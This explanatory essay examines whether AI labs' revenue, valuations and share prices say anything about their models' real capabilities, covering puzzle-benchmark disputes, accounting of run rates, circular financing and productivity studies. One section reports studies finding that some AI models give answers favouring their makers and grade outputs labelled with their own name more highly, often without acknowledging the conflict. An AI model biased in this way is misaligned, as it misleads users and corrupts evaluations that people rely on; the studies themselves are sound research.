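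Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote a reply that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author and made two important objections. First, the models had to write out every move and could produce only a limited amount of text, so they might have run out of space. Second, another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those versions.

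The impossibility objection is correct, as anyone can confirm mathematically. The objection about space is only partly right. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, while the models could use 64,000. A lack of space can therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not those on smaller ones. Lawsen later said that his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

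A team in Spain then repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025). Models still struggled with about eight disks even when they could solve the puzzle in smaller steps, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in the models of the time, which labs have since replaced, but they had also made a serious mistake. No one could have used Apple's position in the market to work out which of its results was sound.

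### Do AI models favour the companies that made them?

People increasingly ask AI models about the AI industry, and a model may favour the company that made it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the name of a company in a question. In one test, a user said they were thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. GPT models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

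Some models took the question to be about the company itself, which could justify different answers. A second test mostly avoids this problem. The user showed the model a post by Marcus arguing that language models won't lead to AGI, with an AI company tagged at the end, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with language models. The tag shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when it named Anthropic.

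Nobody can detect this kind of bias in a single answer, so Betley and colleagues asked each question many times and estimated the share of biased answers:

biased share = (F − B) / (1 − B)

F is the share of answers that favour the company when the question names it, and B is the share that would do so anyway. In an invented example, if 50% of a model's answers are favourable when the user names another company and 70% are when the user names the model's own maker, the formula puts the biased share at 40%. Many of the biases in the study were small. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in the bubble test but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the answer. In the AGI test, it mostly didn't mention one. The researchers had developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may make it look worse than other models.

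In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 AI models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question and a plan registered in advance. Other AI models scored how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper adjusted the results because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are more favourable to every company. A score of 0 means that a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 means that it is as favourable as possible to its maker and as harsh as possible to the rest.

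| Maker | Favouritism towards the maker | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The judges marked answers from 1 to 5, so xAI's result amounts to about 0.6 of a mark and OpenAI's to about 0.14. GPT models therefore showed slight favouritism here but none in the bubble test, perhaps because defending a company's reputation is a different task from forecasting.

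Neither study shows that the companies wanted this. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation, or do so accidentally by training it on documents that employees wrote. Finke and Casper also suggest that the bias could arise in a model without either kind of training. All seven companies would profit from models that favour them, yet three showed no sign of having one, so the profit motive is a poor predictor of which models are biased.

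Favouritism matters more when a model acts as a judge. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets. In Finke and Casper's study, the judges weren't told which model had written each answer, and they showed no favouritism. Hiding the names is therefore sensible, but Anthropic can't easily do that when it asks Claude to rate how much of the company's research Claude leads.

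## Can AI labs be overvalued while their systems' capabilities are real?

An AI lab can be overvalued even if its models do everything it says they can. Investors pay for future profits, and a capable model produces large profits only if customers adopt it, it saves or earns them more than it costs, and the lab keeps a good part of that gain instead of losing it to rivals or passing it on to customers through lower prices.

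Ed Zitron could be entirely right about the AI industry's finances, and Claude could still be as good at programming as Anthropic says. Yet some people call AI a bubble and conclude that it doesn't work, while others treat a trillion-dollar valuation as proof that it does.

### How a better model can earn less

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's model does 100 million office tasks a year. Each task is worth $10 to the customer and costs the lab $2 in computing. The lab has no close rivals, so it charges $6 per task.

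profit = number of tasks × (price − cost per task)

The lab then releases a model that can do twice as many of its customers' tasks. Two rivals release equally good models, and competition pushes the price down to $2.50.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 100 million | 200 million |
| Price per task | $6.00 | $2.50 |
| Lab's revenue | $600 million | $500 million |
| Lab's profit | $400 million | $100 million |
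| Customers' gain | $400 million | $1.5 billion |

The total benefit has doubled, from $800 million to $1.6 billion, but the lab's profit has fallen by three-quarters. If investors value the lab at 25 times its profit, its value drops from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. An investor who had correctly predicted the new model's abilities and bought shares at the higher price would have lost most of their money.

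OpenAI has already cut some prices to compete with cheaper models, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026), and The Paypers reports that the company told investors more cuts were possible. Lower prices needn't ruin a lab if its costs fall too. In the example, the lab would still earn $400 million if the new model's computing cost only 50 cents per task.

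Small changes in profitability can greatly change what a lab is worth. Before Anthropic published its finances, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40 to 50% to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. A margin below 35% would make the company worth 70 to 81% less by PitchBook's calculation, although customers might not notice any difference in Claude.

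To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60% a year for four years from its level in the third quarter of 2026. That is possible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but the IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion, over 50% more than the valuation PitchBook examined.

### The internet worked, but many investors lost money

Investors in the late 1990s were right that the internet would change the economy. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite still fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and it took about 15 years to return to its peak.

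Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then lost more than 80% of their value and didn't regain their old peak until December 2025. By then its annual revenue had tripled, from about $19 billion to about $57 billion. People who bought at the peak were right about the internet and about Cisco's growth, but they paid too much.

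Some claims about the internet were also false. Executives at the telecoms company WorldCom said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was roughly doubling each year. Telecoms companies laid far more cable than anyone then needed, partly because they believed the higher figure. The executives were wrong about how fast internet use was growing, but the internet could do what its engineers said.

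One example isn't enough to determine whether AI shares are overpriced. The comparison may even be too favorable to AI investors, because cables can stay useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years.

### What does $17 billion in revenue prove?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and it had an operating loss of $567 million. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through expensive short-term contracts. A company might well sign such contracts if demand had grown faster than it expected.

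The best evidence that Claude is useful comes from customers who buy more after trying it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. A polished demonstration might sell a company a useless product once, but thousands of companies would be unlikely to keep spending more on it.

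This is evidence about what current models do for paying customers. It doesn't show that Claude could do a programmer's whole job or that AGI will arrive within a couple of years.

Some of the revenue may also come from distillation, in which other developers use Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic has tried to limit the practice, but didn't disclose in its amended filing how much revenue was involved. A developer who pays to copy Claude must think Claude is good, but may stop paying once the copy is ready. Such sales can therefore support Anthropic's claims about Claude while being a poor reason to buy its shares.

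### Why did OpenAI's revenue seem to fall by $20 billion?

Labs often advertise their run rate instead of their revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* describes run rate as a sometimes misleading measure, often calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. For a fast-growing company, the two numbers can be very different. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company's revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion.

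Anthropic's later run-rate claims have closely matched its revenue. It claimed a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $46 billion.

OpenAI's figures are more confusing. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion. OpenAI hadn't lost $20 billion of business in between, because the reports described different things:

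| Date of report | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| August | over $40 billion | run rate in mid-August, including some sales by Microsoft that no longer earned OpenAI money |
| 29 September | nearly $70 billion | an estimate apparently meant for comparison with Anthropic |
| 8 October | about $50 billion | run rate at the end of September, by OpenAI's own method |
| 9 October | at least $70 billion | OpenAI's forecast of its run rate at the end of 2026 |

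Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. Both methods follow the accounting rules and give the same profit, but the difference makes Anthropic look bigger next to OpenAI than it would if they used the same method.

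*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects conflicting accounts of who produced the $70 billion estimate. The *Financial Times* attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

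OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion implies that its run rate ended the quarter at $50 billion rather than $70 billion. If the run rate grew steadily by 70% to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, and the quarter's revenue would have been about $9.7 billion. With the same growth to $70 billion, revenue would have been about $13.6 billion.

The higher figure could still be a fair estimate by Anthropic's method, but only if cloud companies were keeping about $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's models. It could also be a mistake: increasing August's $40 billion by 70% gives $68 billion, but this would count the growth between June and August twice. Nobody has published the investor's calculation, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

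OpenAI was negotiating a funding round at the time, so it stood to gain from the higher figure. Investors in other companies also reacted to the figure. Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, were up 5.3% on the day of the first report. But the dispute over whether OpenAI should record all of a customer's payment or only part of it has almost no bearing on what GPT-6 Astra can do.

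### Are low prices and circular deals inflating the figures?

A lab that sells its product for less than it costs to provide can attract customers who would never pay the full cost. If so, its revenue shows that customers will buy at the low price, but not that the product is worth that cost.

This objection is fairly weak for Anthropic as a whole. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so on average Anthropic probably charged customers well above what it cost to serve them. Some products, such as subscriptions for heavy users, may still lose money.

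The objection is stronger for OpenAI, which spent more than $2 for every $1 it took in that quarter. But labs spend much of their money developing future models, so an overall loss doesn't prove that customers are paying too little for the current ones.

Critics also worry about circular financing, in which suppliers invest in a customer that then buys their products. The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell AI chips, took part in Anthropic's private share sale. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps design those chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt.

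Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on that company's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but the lab's revenue hasn't changed. This kind of circular financing mainly makes suppliers' sales look better, so it is a weak objection to treating the lab's revenue as evidence that its models are useful. The objection would be stronger if the suppliers also agreed to buy the lab's services. InterCapital says that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, but doesn't say how much of that comes from Anthropic's investors.

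These deals make the industry more fragile. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the chipmaker would lose both its investment and its best customer. An analyst quoted by Reuters says that OpenAI accounts for around half of the computing that Oracle has agreed to supply, so problems at one lab could quickly spread to other companies.

### What are customers getting for their money?

Companies can spend a lot on AI because their executives are enthusiastic, without checking whether the spending pays off. AI labs' revenue therefore can't show whether it does, so we need evidence about what customers produce with AI.

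Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

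| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A lab could truthfully say that its tools increase coding activity by 180%, and a critic could truthfully say that they increase finished software by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of work where the two matter equally, this gives:

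output = (½ × AI^−3 + ½ × human^−3)^(−1/3)

If the contributions of AI and people both start at 1, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over their part of the work.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

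*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average developer's output was 2.09 times its earlier level, but some of that increase might have happened without AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

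Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If other customers behave similarly, Anthropic's revenue could grow far faster than the benefit to its customers.

AI may still have been a bargain for this company. If a developer costs $15,000 a month to employ, $856 adds less than 6%, so even a 14% increase in useful output would more than cover it. But He and colleagues couldn't measure how useful the extra code was. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved more of them without comment. The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but hidden faults can take longer to appear.

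McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covers many more kinds of business but relies on what people say about their own companies. It collected 1,719 responses in May and June. 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 20% said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of the cost, but 32% said theirs had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

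A worker who finishes a report an hour early doesn't raise the company's profit unless the company can use that hour. Competition can also force the company to pass the gains to its customers, and many respondents may not know what affects their employer's profit. McKinsey also has a financial interest, since it recommends that companies redesign their work around AI and sells advice on how to do it.

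Together, these studies support the claim that AI helps people produce more, at least in programming, but they offer much less evidence that companies already earn enough from AI to justify ever-larger budgets.

### Would a crash show that the critics were right?

A crash would vindicate critics who say that AI shares cost too much, but it would be weak evidence against the labs' capability claims. Suppose someone is 80% confident that Claude can do a certain kind of work. They think there is a 60% chance of a crash if Claude can't do the work, and a 40% chance even if it can, because of price wars and excessive borrowing. After a crash, their confidence should fall only to about 73%.

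A high share price is also weak evidence that the claims are true. Investors base their valuations largely on test results, revenue and customers' experience, so someone who has already studied these learns little more from the price. Investors can be badly wrong, as they were about Theranos. Anthropic's shares reached $115 on their first day of trading and fell below $83 within a week, but nobody suggested that Claude's abilities had declined by a similar amount.

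If an AI lab's share price crashed, the cause would be better evidence about its systems' capabilities than the crash itself. If Anthropic's shares collapsed because a rival offered an equally good model for half the price, that would be no reason to doubt what Claude can do. But if they collapsed because customers had found that Claude kept failing at their work, those failures would be strong evidence against Anthropic's claims, and they would be just as strong if the share price had not moved.
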